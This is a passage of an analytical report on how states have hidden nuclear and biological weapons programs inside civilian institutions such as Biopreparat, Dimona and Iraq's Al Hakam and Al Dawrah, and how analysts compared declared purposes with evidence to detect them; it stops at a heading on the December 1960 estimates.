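# Weapons programs hidden inside civilian institutions: how to detect them, and what this means for AI

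## What it means to hide a weapons program in a civilian institution

A state hides a weapons program in a civilian institution when it does secret military work inside an organization that it presents to outsiders as civilian, such as a pharmaceutical agency, a research reactor, a vaccine plant or a trading company. Governments have hidden nuclear, chemical and biological work this way. The Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons research through Biopreparat, an organization with a civilian cover story. An Israeli official told American diplomats in 1960 that the reactor site at Dimona was a textile plant. Iraq made botulinum toxin in a factory that a foreign company had built to produce a livestock vaccine.

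*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a small germ-warfare laboratory that the Red Army set up in Moscow in the 1920s under the name Scientific Research Institute of Health. In 1928 the Soviet leadership also gave military tasks in this field to the People's Health Commissariat, a civilian agency that ran at least 35 institutions in subjects such as epidemiology and microbiology.

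The declared purpose of a site or body is what its owner officially says it is for. A cover story is a false or partial account that the owner gives to outsiders. A partial account is often harder to see through because the civilian work is real. The Iraqi vaccine factory at Al Dawrah, in the suburbs of Baghdad, is an example. According to *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), a summary by UNMOVIC, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq until 2003, the factory was a legitimate producer of vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease, which was endemic in Iraq, and the weapons program took it over only in 1990.

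### Two things that look similar

A secret military site has no civilian work to serve as cover. The Soviet Union tested biological weapons on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, relying on distance rather than a cover story. The compound at Sverdlovsk was also military. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) recounts that when anthrax broke out downwind of it in 1979, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. That lie hid the cause of the outbreak but did not disguise the compound as a civilian institution. An analyst studying a closed base has to find out what work is done there, but in a civilian institution the analyst has to judge whether the visible work accounts for everything there.

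A site can move from one category to the other. Iraq built Al Hakam, its main plant for biological agents, in the desert between March and December 1988, using no foreign contractors and keeping the location classified. The plant had no civilian cover story until May 1991, after the Gulf War, when Iraq told the United Nations that it was a legitimate plant for the future production of vaccines or single-cell protein (protein from microorganisms). Iraq later claimed that it had only ever intended the plant to make animal feed, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

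A hidden weapons program also differs from an openly acknowledged dual-use industry, one whose technology has both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone does little to identify a suspect. (Biologists often use the term for research that benefits people but that terrorists could also misuse, as the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) does.) An open industry can have a very large military capability. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a study for the US Congress, put the world's surplus of separated plutonium from commercial reactors at about 70 tonnes, and expected European and Japanese plans to add more than 10 tonnes a year. Such plutonium can make a crude bomb, but inspectors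 counted it and the governments concerned did not deny having it. This report is about capabilities of this kind that are concealed.

### What the civilian body supplies

A civilian institution gives a weapons program a reason to own equipment and employ specialists. For biological weapons, that reason can cover nearly all the equipment. UNMOVIC concluded that all biological production equipment is inherently dual-use, with no features that point unambiguously to forbidden work. Iraq equipped Al Hakam partly with equipment from a single-cell protein plant and fermenters from a veterinary laboratory. Fermenters are closed tanks in which industry grows microorganisms, and the laboratory had an ordinary reason to own them.

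A second benefit is access to foreign suppliers, though Iraq had mixed results. Foreign companies had largely designed and built Iraq's chemical weapons complex near Samarra, and their contractors' presence exposed its purpose. Governments then tightened trade rules. For Al Hakam, Iraq issued purchase contracts under the names of other Iraqi organizations, but it never received the large fermenters it wanted in 1988 because the prospective suppliers could not get export licenses. Al Dawrah worked out better for the program, since the foreign builder had delivered a complete, genuine vaccine plant years before anyone misused it. Nuclear suppliers are more demanding. In 1956 the United States offered Israel a larger reactor and heavy water, a material that lets a reactor run on natural uranium, only under stricter controls. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and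 Burr, 2015) shows that Israel then got the heavy water from Norway with a promise of peaceful use.

A civilian employer can also hire people who would turn down a job in a weapons laboratory, and can tell them only part of what their work is for. It is hard to know how much this mattered. The Soviet program was so secretive that, Zilinskas reports, even managers at Biopreparat lacked the clearance to learn about decisions at the top. But he also argues that Soviet bioscientists "played the military card" around 1970, because their field had fallen behind and military backing was a way to bring genetic engineering into the country. If he is right, at least some of the scientists did not have to be deceived.

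The last benefit is protection from other governments, including friendly ones. Cohen and Burr judge that Israel aimed the secrecy around Dimona primarily at the United States, which opposed the spread of nuclear weapons and could have pressed France, the main supplier, to end the project or open it to inspection. The Soviet Union was hiding its program from its partners in a treaty that banned such programs entirely. A civilian account also gives a government that wants to avoid a quarrel something to accept for the time being, even when its own experts doubt it.

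### The two treaties

Most of the cases turn on two agreements, and they differ in what they let an outsider check.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also agree not to acquire weapons or equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. Whether an agent is legal therefore depends on why it is held and in what amount. A flask of anthrax bacteria may be lawful in a vaccine institute and unlawful in a neighbouring building that has no peaceful use for it. The treaty has no standing inspectorate to check. A member that suspects a violation can consult the other state under Article V or ask the UN Security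 Council to investigate under Article VI, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, usually shortened to NPT, opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to the IAEA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1970), a circular from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* contains a bargain for everyone else:

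- Under Article II they agree not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.
- Under Article III they accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These cover all such material in all their peaceful nuclear activities.
- Under Article IV they keep an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

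The NPT does not limit how far a member may enrich uranium or forbid it to separate plutonium, and Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. A state could therefore build much of what a weapons program needs openly and under inspection, then withdraw. Israel's cover story for Dimona protected the project from political pressure and demands for inspection, but it did not hide a breach of the NPT, because Dimona predates the treaty.

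### Nuclear material and microbes

The material for a nuclear weapon can be made in two ways. The first is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Low-enriched uranium fuels reactors, and highly enriched uranium is used in weapons. The second way is to run a reactor, which creates plutonium in its fuel, and then separate the plutonium chemically from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing.

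Both routes have civilian uses, which makes a civilian cover possible, but they are expensive and leave traces. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1993 that the cheapest open route to one bomb a year would cost about $200 million, and that a larger secret program might cost 10 to 50 times as much and still be discovered. It also inferred that, because NPT members may not keep unsafeguarded plants that handle nuclear material, the discovery of one would probably mean an illegal weapons program. Military uses other than weapons, such as submarine propulsion, are an exception and fall outside the IAEA's inspections.

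There is no such shortcut in biology. A factory that makes vaccines or antibiotics grows microorganisms in fermenters from a small starting culture, under controlled conditions, and then processes what it has grown. A plant that makes a biological agent does much the same with much the same machines. UNMOVIC found that Al Dawrah needed only minor adjustments to change its product. The two kinds of work are even more alike at the research stage, because developing an offensive agent and developing a vaccine against it take the same know-how and laboratory techniques. A state also doesn't need a large stockpile, because it can grow agent in days to weeks. According to the same 1993 study, a large arsenal might cost less than $10 million.

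Chemical weapons fall somewhere in between. Ordinary chemical plants use most of the same equipment as weapons plants, but the agents have almost no civilian use, so a sample from the production line can be nearly conclusive evidence of weapons production.

### Three hypotheses

Someone who has to judge a civilian body is choosing among three accounts of it:

1. The body is wholly civilian.
2. The body is civilian, and the state keeps a weapons option ready within it.
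3. The body covers an active weapons program.

Equipment alone seldom shows whether a site is wholly civilian, keeps a weapons option ready, or runs an active weapons program, because all three would involve roughly the same fermenters or centrifuges. Better evidence is a feature of a site, a purchase or a budget that the declared purpose does not explain. Such a mismatch counts against the wholly civilian account, but it may not help distinguish a ready option from an active program.

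Political scientists call keeping such an option hedging. A hedging state deliberately keeps a latent capability, meaning civilian technology and skill that would let it make a weapon fairly quickly, but has not decided to build one. Narang (2016), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, lists hedging with three other strategies: sprinting, hiding and "sheltered pursuit", in which a state builds its weapon under a stronger power's protection. His later book describes six strategies. *Seeking the Bomb*, the Arms Control Association's review of it, explains that three of these are forms of hedging by states that have not yet decided to build. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, he names Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Iran among the countries where hedging is prominent.

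In this scheme, a decision separates hedging from a weapons program, and equipment alone doesn't show whether that decision has been made. Dimona shows how fine the distinction can be. Cohen and Burr describe Israel's original commitment as one to an option to produce nuclear weapons, while the US intelligence estimate of December 1960 called plutonium for weapons at least one major purpose of the site. Idle machinery does not prove hedging either. Hoffman describes the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan as a weapons factory where the Soviet Union stood ready to make tons of anthrax if Moscow gave the order, so its standby capacity was part of an active program.

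Whether a site is part of a weapons program can also change over time. UN inspectors visited Al Dawrah from September 1991 to 1995 and concluded that it was legitimate because they saw no change to its original design. Iraq had built it for a legitimate purpose but used it in its biological weapons program in 1990, which the inspectors learned only when Iraq admitted it in August 1995. Legitimate sites also came under suspicion. UN member states gave the inspectors a list of suspected Iraqi sites, and none of those inspected turned out to have had any part in the program. The list omitted three sites that did, Al Hakam, Al Dawrah and Al Fudaliyah.

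| Body | Dates | Declared purpose | Actual purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat, Soviet Union | from the mid-1970s; a defector described it in 1989 | civilian work | research on biological weapons |
| Dimona, Israel | French deal 1957; US discovery 1960 | textile plant, then peaceful reactor | plutonium, with weapons at least one major purpose (US estimate, 1960) |
| Al Hakam, Iraq | built 1988; Iraq admitted its use in 1995 | vaccines and animal feed | botulinum toxin and anthrax |
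| Al Dawrah, Iraq | converted 1990; Iraq admitted it in 1995 | livestock vaccine, genuine until 1990 | botulinum toxin |
| Al Fudaliyah, Iraq | taken over 1990; Iraq admitted it in 1995 | agricultural and water research, genuine | aflatoxin |

After its work in Iraq, UNMOVIC advised inspectors to use interviews, financial and procurement records, personal associations and chains of command as well as samples. An analyst can start by asking who owns the organization, who directs it and whom it answers to, an approach that suits Biopreparat. The analyst can then compare the declared purpose with the physical site, as at Dimona and at Libya's chemical plant at Rabta. The last step is to trace the purchases, the money and the ownership of any front company, a firm that looks private or civilian but buys or works for a state program.

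Sampling requires access to the site, as it did at Iran's Kalaye Electric workshop and its enrichment plant at Natanz. Visits also require access, and the owners can prepare for them. Analysts then weigh the testimony of defectors, insiders who leave a program and describe it to another state, against the other evidence. They can then assess how likely it is that the institution is hiding a weapons program, or only preserving the option to start one. Analysts can try the same steps on a commercial AI developer, a company that trains advanced AI models and sells access to them, to see whether a state could run a secret program inside it and how anyone would know.

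## Finding out how the cover is organized: the Soviet Biopreparat network

Biopreparat was a Soviet state agency for medicines and microbiology, and much of its visible work was genuine. By the late 1980s it controlled the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics. It also ran the civilian-looking part of the Soviet biological weapons program, in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. An analyst could not have determined its purpose from its equipment, so the first questions are about the organization: who owns it, who sets its tasks, who pays for them, who inside it knows what the work is for, and how much of the civilian work is real.

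### Where the answers come from

Most of the evidence on Biopreparat is testimony. The fullest account is the 900-page history that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published in 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists' review, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they worked on it for about ten years and interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists, along with dozens of other sources. They caution that large gaps remain. There are also memoirs, including *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), which describes the agency from its Moscow headquarters. Ken Alibek, an army colonel and physician, was Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 until he left for the United States in 1992.

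Documents are scarcer. *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Rimmington, 2021) draws on papers in Russian state archives, business letters, and interviews with British companies that had dealt with Biopreparat. These sources are more likely to show its civilian side. Historians have also obtained a few Central Committee papers from the last Soviet years, but the Defense Ministry's files remain closed. According to *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006), Russians who reveal details of secret programs from before 1992 risk prison. Scientists in the other former Soviet republics talk more freely but know less.

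Nearly all the witnesses come from Biopreparat, although Zilinskas judged the part of the program that the Defense Ministry ran itself to be larger and more important. The official admissions are also in dispute. On Zilinskas's reading, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged publicly in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program in breach of the treaty. *Re-evaluating Russia's biological weapons policy, as reflected in the Criminal Code* (2006) concludes that several well-known official statements, read in context, admit neither an offensive program nor a breach.

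### A civilian owner and a military customer

Biopreparat was officially part of civilian industry. The Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry, a civilian government agency, ordered its creation on 24 April 1974 as the All-Union Science Production Association Biopreparat. Two months later it took over several factories, including the chemical works at Berdsk and Omutninsk.

Tracing the history of those factories would have led to the military. Construction at Berdsk, near Novosibirsk, began in 1957, and a government decree of August 1958 led to the Omutninsk plant. Both plants made civilian microbiological products, but planners intended them to switch to biological agents in a war. In August 1958 the Defense Ministry also set up a Scientific-Research Technical Bureau. Its staff developed technology for dual-use pharmaceutical and microbiological plants and kept the military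 sections of those plants in constant readiness. Most of the bureau's key people moved to Biopreparat in 1974.

The decision behind the 1974 order dated from 1971. Zilinskas describes a top secret edict from that year in which the Soviet leadership gave high priority to biotechnology for military use and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. A second edict, in 1974, launched a program to apply biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. An outsider who wondered why the country was suddenly building microbiology institutes could find a true but incomplete reason in the second edict.

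The Fifteenth Directorate, which the military leadership set up in the early 1970s to run the expanded program, directed the weapons work. Zilinskas's 2006 article describes institutes under Biopreparat and under the civilian ministries of health and agriculture that in practice followed the directorate's orders. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) coordinated all Soviet military production. Alibek and Handelman recall that its last five-year plan for Biopreparat listed nearly 300 projects, and that Biopreparat's managers called the Defense Ministry "the Customer". The commission seems to have had little part in the original decision, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that its later role was crucial to keeping the program going.

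The research program on weapons against people was code-named Ferment. A parallel program, Ekology, covered weapons against animals and plants and belonged mainly to the Agriculture Ministry. Five Biopreparat sites, whose public names sounded like those of ordinary scientific institutes, did most of the work for Ferment.

| Place | Public name | Main field |
|---|---|---|
| Koltsovo, near Novosibirsk | Institute of Molecular Biology, or Vektor | viruses |
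| Obolensk, Moscow region | Institute of Applied Microbiology | bacteria |
| Lyubuchany, Moscow region | Institute of Immunology | the immune system and vaccines |
| Leningrad | Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations | peptides (short protein chains) and product formulation |
| Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan | Progress Scientific and Production Base | development and production |

None of these names was false. The institute at Obolensk, for example, did study applied microbiology. An analyst who compared each institute's name with its scientists' published research could have found a match every time.

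Biopreparat's leadership fit its cover as a drug agency less well. All three of its directors between 1974 and 2001 were generals or colonels, as were both men who served as first deputy director between 1978 and 1992. They did not advertise their ranks. Alibek never wore his uniform in Moscow, and he carried two versions of the internal passport that every Soviet citizen needed, one giving his military rank and the other only his civilian job.

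Biopreparat's funding is the least documented part of its organization. Alibek writes that he drew the combined pay of a senior bureaucrat and a high-ranking officer, which at least shows that his salary came from two budgets. *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), a public booklet from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, had already stated that the Defense Ministry funded much of the expertise at Soviet microbiological institutes. Former weapons scientists credited Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who did most to persuade the leadership to back genetic engineering, with the remark that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas allows that the remark may be apocryphal. A better clue is that Biopreparat's institutes received less money after Mikhail Gorbachev approved a secret decree in 1987 to scale back the weapons program. The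 weapons budget had therefore probably been covering a good part of their costs.

### Cover stories in layers

Soviet officials used the word "legend" for a cover story, and each Biopreparat institute had two, one inside the other.

The outer legend, or cover story, was that the institutes did civilian research. It had to be partly true, and about 15 percent of the work at the main institutes was civilian, which gave the staff real work to describe to local people.

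The inner legend was that the institute did secret research on defense against biological attack. This also had a real basis, because the Soviet Union had a defensive program, Problem 5. From the 1960s its lead agency was the anti-plague system, a network of institutes under the Health Ministry that protected the country from dangerous diseases. If a provincial official became curious about the local Biopreparat institute, its managers told him that the work was defensive and therefore secret. This explained why the institute had guards and worked with germs, and it described work that the treaty allows.

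Only people with a special clearance knew what the inner cover story concealed. *Biological Warfare and Bioterrorism*, the text of an online course, ranks this "Series F" clearance above Top Secret. About 30 of Vektor's roughly 4,200 employees held it.

Whether the other 4,170 were really unaware is less clear. According to Zilinskas's 2006 article, most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know the ultimate purpose of their work. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist who headed its research council, thought that only someone very inexperienced could have failed to see it. People who worked on weapons and later speak to foreigners also have a reason to say they didn't know. Still, a technician could guess what his own laboratory was for and know nothing about the other institutes, the production plants or the plans for war. Two KGB departments in each institute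 maintained this separation by controlling its documents and all its communications.

Managers told recruits to the military institutes about the treaty and said the Americans were cheating on it. Biopreparat's scientists say nobody told them about the treaty. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, had reported the treaty's entry into force but left out the articles that contain the ban. Every former weapons scientist Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had to attend KGB briefings, where the briefers said the United States had an offensive program and the Soviet Union therefore had to have one too. Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism.

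The United States ended its biological weapons program in 1969, but in the late 1960s American agencies also ran a covert disinformation effort implying that a secret US program existed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this a horrendous mistake and think it may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. The Politburo papers that historians have seen don't mention the effort, so its effect on the leadership is uncertain.

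Managers also knew only parts of the program. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed the Leningrad institute until he defected in 1989, knew only from friends what was in the memorandum Ovchinnikov had written to propose the program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked their interviewees how the armed forces intended to use the weapons. None had been cleared to know, so they offered educated guesses based on conversations with military colleagues. Alibek worked in the program's laboratories for thirteen years before he moved to headquarters in 1987, but he did not meet officers from the unit responsible for arming bombers and missiles with what Biopreparat made until 1988. They did not tell him which cities were targets, and he did not ask. He found that he learned more in smoking breaks than from a month of memos. In 1990 apparently only four men in the leadership knew the whole program: Gorbachev,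 the defense minister, the head of the KGB and the party secretary for the defense industry.

According to Zilinskas's 2006 article, scientists at the anti-plague institutes did not know about Ferment, with the possible exception of some directors, but the Ferment scientists at Biopreparat knew about Problem 5 because they used it as their cover. The two groups nevertheless worked together on a joint project between 1983 and 1990. The anti-plague institute at Volgograd supplied organisms and methods, Lyubuchany studied the immune response, and Obolensk did the weapons development. The work at Volgograd and Lyubuchany would have looked like medical research to almost any visitor.

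This limits what an analyst can learn from interviews. A Volgograd scientist could have honestly described the project as defensive work, so checking the scientist's sincerity would not have helped reveal the project's true purpose.

### Real medicines, and factories with a second job

Biopreparat was part of a very large civilian industry. The Defense Intelligence Agency reported in 1986 that Soviet factories made over a million tons of single-cell protein a year for livestock, more than any other country. It also reported that the Soviet Union depended on its microbiological industry for vitamins, antibiotics and vaccines. The civilian share of Biopreparat's own work grew after Gorbachev came to power in 1985. By 1988 Biopreparat had at least 40 facilities in 15 cities, and Western pharmaceutical companies were dealing with it. One of their main contacts was Alibek, who had supervised weapons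 tests on Vozrozhdeniye Island.

Estimates of the civilian share of the work differ widely. The Federation of American Scientists describes the staff as more or less evenly divided between new weapons and work on cures and antidotes, which implies a far larger civilian share than the 15 percent at the main institutes. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because the institutes did the weapons research, while the wider network included factories with large civilian output. "Cures and antidotes" could also include vaccines to protect Soviet troops, which a weapons program needs. An estimate for the late 1980s should also be higher than one for the 1970s. Neither estimate comes from published accounts, and an analyst would be unwise to rely on either.

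Some of the factories were also meant to make weapons in wartime. Besides Berdsk and Omutninsk, there were plants at Stepnogorsk, Penza and Kurgan, and the Agriculture Ministry had its own at Pokrov and Vladimir. In peacetime such a plant could make ordinary products, and its managers could show outsiders real customers and deliveries. Stepnogorsk was less civilian than the rest. After the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, the authorities closed the production unit in Sverdlovsk and, as Zilinskas reports, moved its function to Stepnogorsk. This put the work of a closed army compound under a civilian name, so someone watching only the military sites would have seen a weapons plant shut down.

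A conversion plant makes the civilian products it claims to make, so checking those products would not expose it. The mismatch is in the plant itself, which has equipment that the products never use, or standby staff with nothing to do in peacetime. Finding it requires comparing the installed equipment with the production figures, which the Soviet Union had no obligation to allow.

### How big it was

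Published figures for the network's size look inconsistent at first.

| Source | Sites | Staff | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rimmington | five main research institutes and five dual-use plants, plus design and pilot facilities | 30,000–40,000 | Biopreparat |
| *Biological Warfare and Bioterrorism* | three dozen by the end of the 1980s | at least 30,000 | Biopreparat |
| Alibek and Handelman | more than 40 in Russia and Kazakhstan | not given | the network around Biopreparat |
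| Federation of American Scientists, first estimate | 20–30 laboratories and institutes | 25,000–32,000, plus about 10,000 in Defense Ministry laboratories | the whole program at its peak |
| Federation of American Scientists, second estimate | at least 47 laboratories and test sites | more than 40,000, of whom 9,000 were scientists | sites across Russia |

Much of the disagreement about the network's size is over what to count. Adding the Defense Ministry's laboratories to the Federation of American Scientists' first estimate brings it to between 35,000 and 42,000 people, close to its second estimate. Site counts vary more because one author counts major institutes and another also includes design bureaus, pilot plants and factories. Estimates also depend on the year, since the network grew in the 1980s. Accounts that cover only Russia leave out Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan.

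The staff totals are probably a poor guide to how many people worked on weapons. They include antibiotic workers, cleaners and drivers, and if Vektor was typical, fewer than one employee in a hundred was cleared to know the program's real purpose. The number of cleared employees matters more for detection because it is roughly how many people could have knowingly exposed the program. Biopreparat did not rely on all forty thousand employees to keep the secret, which they could not have done.

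### What outsiders could have noticed before 1989

American analysts correctly suspected that the Soviet Union was cheating, but they looked for much of the program in the wrong part of the government. In the 1986 booklet, the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that the size and scope of Soviet work went beyond any reasonable peaceful or protective need. It also noted that biotechnology had become a top Soviet priority in 1974, the year Biopreparat was founded. But in the chapter on organization, it wrote that the army's Chemical Troops oversaw the development, testing and storage of biological weapons, and that large-scale production took place at installations the Defense Ministry had established and controlled. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who reviewed the declassified American reports, rated the intelligence of the 1970s as meager and often of dubious value, and that of the 1980s as only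 somewhat better.

One clue in the network's structure was that the Soviet literature did not describe a defensive program, as Zilinskas found in a 2006 article. Soviet scientists could lawfully have published much of their defensive research, and other countries would have expected them to. Anti-plague scientists did publish some work that would have counted as defensive, but they never identified it as such. This clue has only some weight, because the Soviet government was secretive about most things and may have hidden lawful work for that reason alone.

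Unlike the other anti-plague institutes, the one in Volgograd had no natural outbreak area nearby to study and no field stations to supervise, because a 1971 government decree had turned it over to Problem 5. A foreign epidemiologist who knew the system could have asked what a plague institute was doing in a place without plague. A truthful answer would have revealed the program for defense against biological weapons, but not Ferment, the offensive program hidden behind it.

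Addresses and personnel were also possible clues. Institutes received their mail at numbered post office boxes. Officers from the Defense Ministry's bureau for dual-use plants held management posts in a pharmaceutical agency, although a foreign service would have needed good files on individual Soviet officers to notice. The Moscow headquarters was in the former mansion of the vodka merchant Pyotr Smirnoff, behind a concrete wall on a small side street that KGB guards watched from inside. Alibek recalls that a car with American diplomatic plates once parked opposite. Several people got out, looked briefly at the fence and drove away, and the staff talked about it for days.

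Nearly all of these clues fit the inner legend, that the program was defensive, as well as they fit the truth. A secret defensive program would also have guards, box numbers and officers in civilian clothes, and it would keep a plague institute busy far from any plague. A defensive purpose would not so easily explain factories where a permanent staff kept military sections ready for war, but no foreigner could see those sections from the street.

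## Comparing the declared purpose with the site: Dimona and Rabta

Foreigners could see much more of Dimona. In late 1960 American and British military attachés photographed the construction site, where a reactor dome was plainly visible. By then Israel had been building there for at least two years. Various US offices held reports of French help, Norwegian heavy water and a large secret project in the Negev, but nobody had compared those reports with what Israel said it was doing.

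### Two lists

The analyst first lists what the declared purpose would need: the size of the buildings, materials, electricity, the number and training of staff, a sensible location, a plausible budget and a normal level of guarding. The list should also include what an honest project would show outsiders, such as customers, publications or an opening ceremony. The analyst then lists what observers have seen, with a date and source for each item, and crosses off everything the declared purpose explains. Anything left over is a mismatch, and so is anything the purpose needs that nobody can find.

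It is better to write the first list before studying the photographs, because someone who already suspects a weapons plant can find a sinister use for almost any building. If the owner changes its account, the analyst has to start again with a new list. The analyst also needs to weigh an innocent explanation for each leftover item, and a good way to find one is to look at how the same government builds and guards its other projects.

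### The textile plant and the research reactor

The documents describe Israel's claim that the Dimona reactor was a textile plant as a casual remark, rather than the disguise of the popular version. Addy Cohen, a senior Israeli Treasury official, was showing the US ambassador, Ogden Reid, and his staff around by helicopter when one of the Americans asked about a large construction site, and Cohen answered that it was a textile plant. *A Catalogue of Replies Regarding the Reactor* (Williams, 1961), a memo Williams wrote after leaving his post as deputy head of the US embassy, dates the remark to September 1960. An embassy telegram from December 1960, which Avner Cohen and Burr published, dates it to a flight in February.

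In 2015 Addy Cohen, aged 87, said he had made up the textile plant answer on the spot, thinking of his wife's relative, an architect who had designed textile plants at Dimona. This is hard to reconcile with his statement to American diplomats in December 1960 that the textile plant "was our story at the time". He may have been covering in 1960 for a colleague's idea or for his own. Either way, the story lasted less than a year.

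Other officials told the Americans that the site was for metallurgical research, a weather installation, part of a new university, or an agricultural experiment station. In about October 1959 the director general of Israel's Development Ministry told the head of the US aid mission that it was a military installation and that the US military attaché should ask the Israeli army about it. Williams called this the most honest answer the Americans got. These accounts could not all be true, and anyone who had compared them would have had a reason to look harder. Williams compared them in January 1961, a month after the secret became public.

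The cover story that lasted was that Dimona was a peaceful research reactor. On 20 December 1960 the Israeli ambassador told Secretary of State Christian Herter that Israel was building a 24-megawatt reactor to develop scientific knowledge for industry, agriculture and medicine, as a step toward building its own power reactors. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told the Israeli parliament much the same the next day, and Israel kept to this account when American teams visited between 1961 and 1969.

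Israel's genuine research reactor at Soreq gave analysts something to compare Dimona with. An American company built the 1-megawatt reactor under Atoms for Peace, a US program to share civilian nuclear technology. It started up at a public ceremony in June 1960, while Israel kept Dimona hidden. Cohen and Burr think that Israel's planners saw this small American package as camouflage for Dimona, and CIA Director Allen Dulles complained to President Eisenhower that Israel was trying to confuse the two. But according to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*, American officials also objected that Israel already had an experimental reactor big enough for the research it described.

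### What the research reactor left unexplained

*Israeli Reactor Site* (1960), an internal report by the Atomic Energy Commission, the US agency then responsible for nuclear energy, makes a comparison close to the one described above. Ernst David Bergmann, who chaired Israel's atomic energy commission, had spoken of a heavy-water research reactor of 10 to 20 megawatts. The American analysts used a 15-megawatt French reactor as a model to work out what such a reactor would look like, then compared the result with the site.

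The last two rows of the table come from Henry Gomberg, a professor of nuclear engineering at the University of Michigan who visited Israel in November 1960 as a guest of its atomic energy commission. He later told American officials that his hosts seemed to have instructions about what not to discuss.

| Feature | What observers reported | Does a 10–20 megawatt research reactor explain it? |
|---|---|---|
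| Heavy water | about 20 tons from Norway | yes, it would use about that much |
| Dome | a large containment building | a dome, yes, but not such a large one |
| Power lines | extensive lines running into the site | no |
| Layout | two construction areas about 1,500 feet apart, with many support buildings | no |
| Security | tight guarding | no |
| Training | more nuclear specialists than Israel's declared programs needed | no |
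| Plutonium | a research institute expecting to handle gram quantities | possibly |

The 20 tons of heavy water were strong evidence that Israel was building a reactor it had not announced, but almost no evidence of what the reactor was for, because they would have suited either a research reactor or one meant to make plutonium for weapons. Gunnar Randers, the director of Norway's atomic energy institute, had written in 1957 that Israel wanted the heavy water for a 40-megawatt "production reactor", but he wrote that to a Norwegian colleague.

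The commission's analysts then asked which other reactors would explain the features of the site that the declared purpose did not. Much depended on a tall cylinder in the photographs. If it was an unfinished exhaust stack, the site probably held an air-cooled reactor of about 100 megawatts, like the one in which France made plutonium at Marcoule. If it was a water tank, the main reactor was probably under the dome. They thought a 100-megawatt heavy-water reactor most likely, with a yield of about 30 kilograms of plutonium a year, but they didn't rule out the others. They were right about the heavy water, but if Randers's figure for the power was correct, they overestimated the power by more than a factor of two.

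The cost estimates were much less useful. Herter said the reactor had cost $40 million to $80 million. Eleven days later Eisenhower said $100 million to $200 million, and historians have not found the basis for his figure. The embassy's estimate was the lowest of the American figures, at about $18 million in foreign currency plus local costs. The *Jerusalem Post* reported 250 million Israeli pounds, and Addy Cohen said Israel had not spent that much yet. The range was so wide that an analyst could have made the budget fit nearly any purpose.

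### How much plutonium the declared reactor could make

The public claim included a number, 24 megawatts, and anyone could have checked what that number allowed. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, meaning a day of running at one megawatt of heat. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", approximately the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. At one gram per megawatt-day, 8 kilograms takes 8,000 megawatt-days:

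- A 1-megawatt reactor needs 8,000 days, or about 22 years.
- A 24-megawatt reactor needs 333 days, or about 11 months.
- A 100-megawatt reactor needs 80 days.

These figures assume that the reactor never stops. The Atomic Energy Commission allowed for interruptions, and its figures of 4 kilograms a year from 15 megawatts and 30 kilograms a year from 100 megawatts imply that a 24-megawatt reactor would take 13 to 15 months. The estimate of 22 years for Soreq is too short because it uses a rule for natural-uranium reactors, which overstates how much plutonium Soreq could make. *Construction Work on Israel's New Atomic Reactor Is Kept No Secret*, a Jewish Telegraphic Agency report from the time, mentions that Soreq ran on enriched uranium. Enriched fuel contains less of the uranium-238 that turns into plutonium.

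So the reactor that Israel admitted to could make about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, while the one it had opened in public could not make that much in a generation. Herter told a French diplomat that the Dimona reactor was at least ten times as large as claimed. If he was right, Israel could have had more bombs sooner, but even the declared size was enough for a weapons program. But a 24-megawatt reactor used only for research would make just as much plutonium, so the calculation could not show what Dimona was for. Its purpose depended more on whether Israel meant to reprocess the used fuel.

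### The estimates of December 1960

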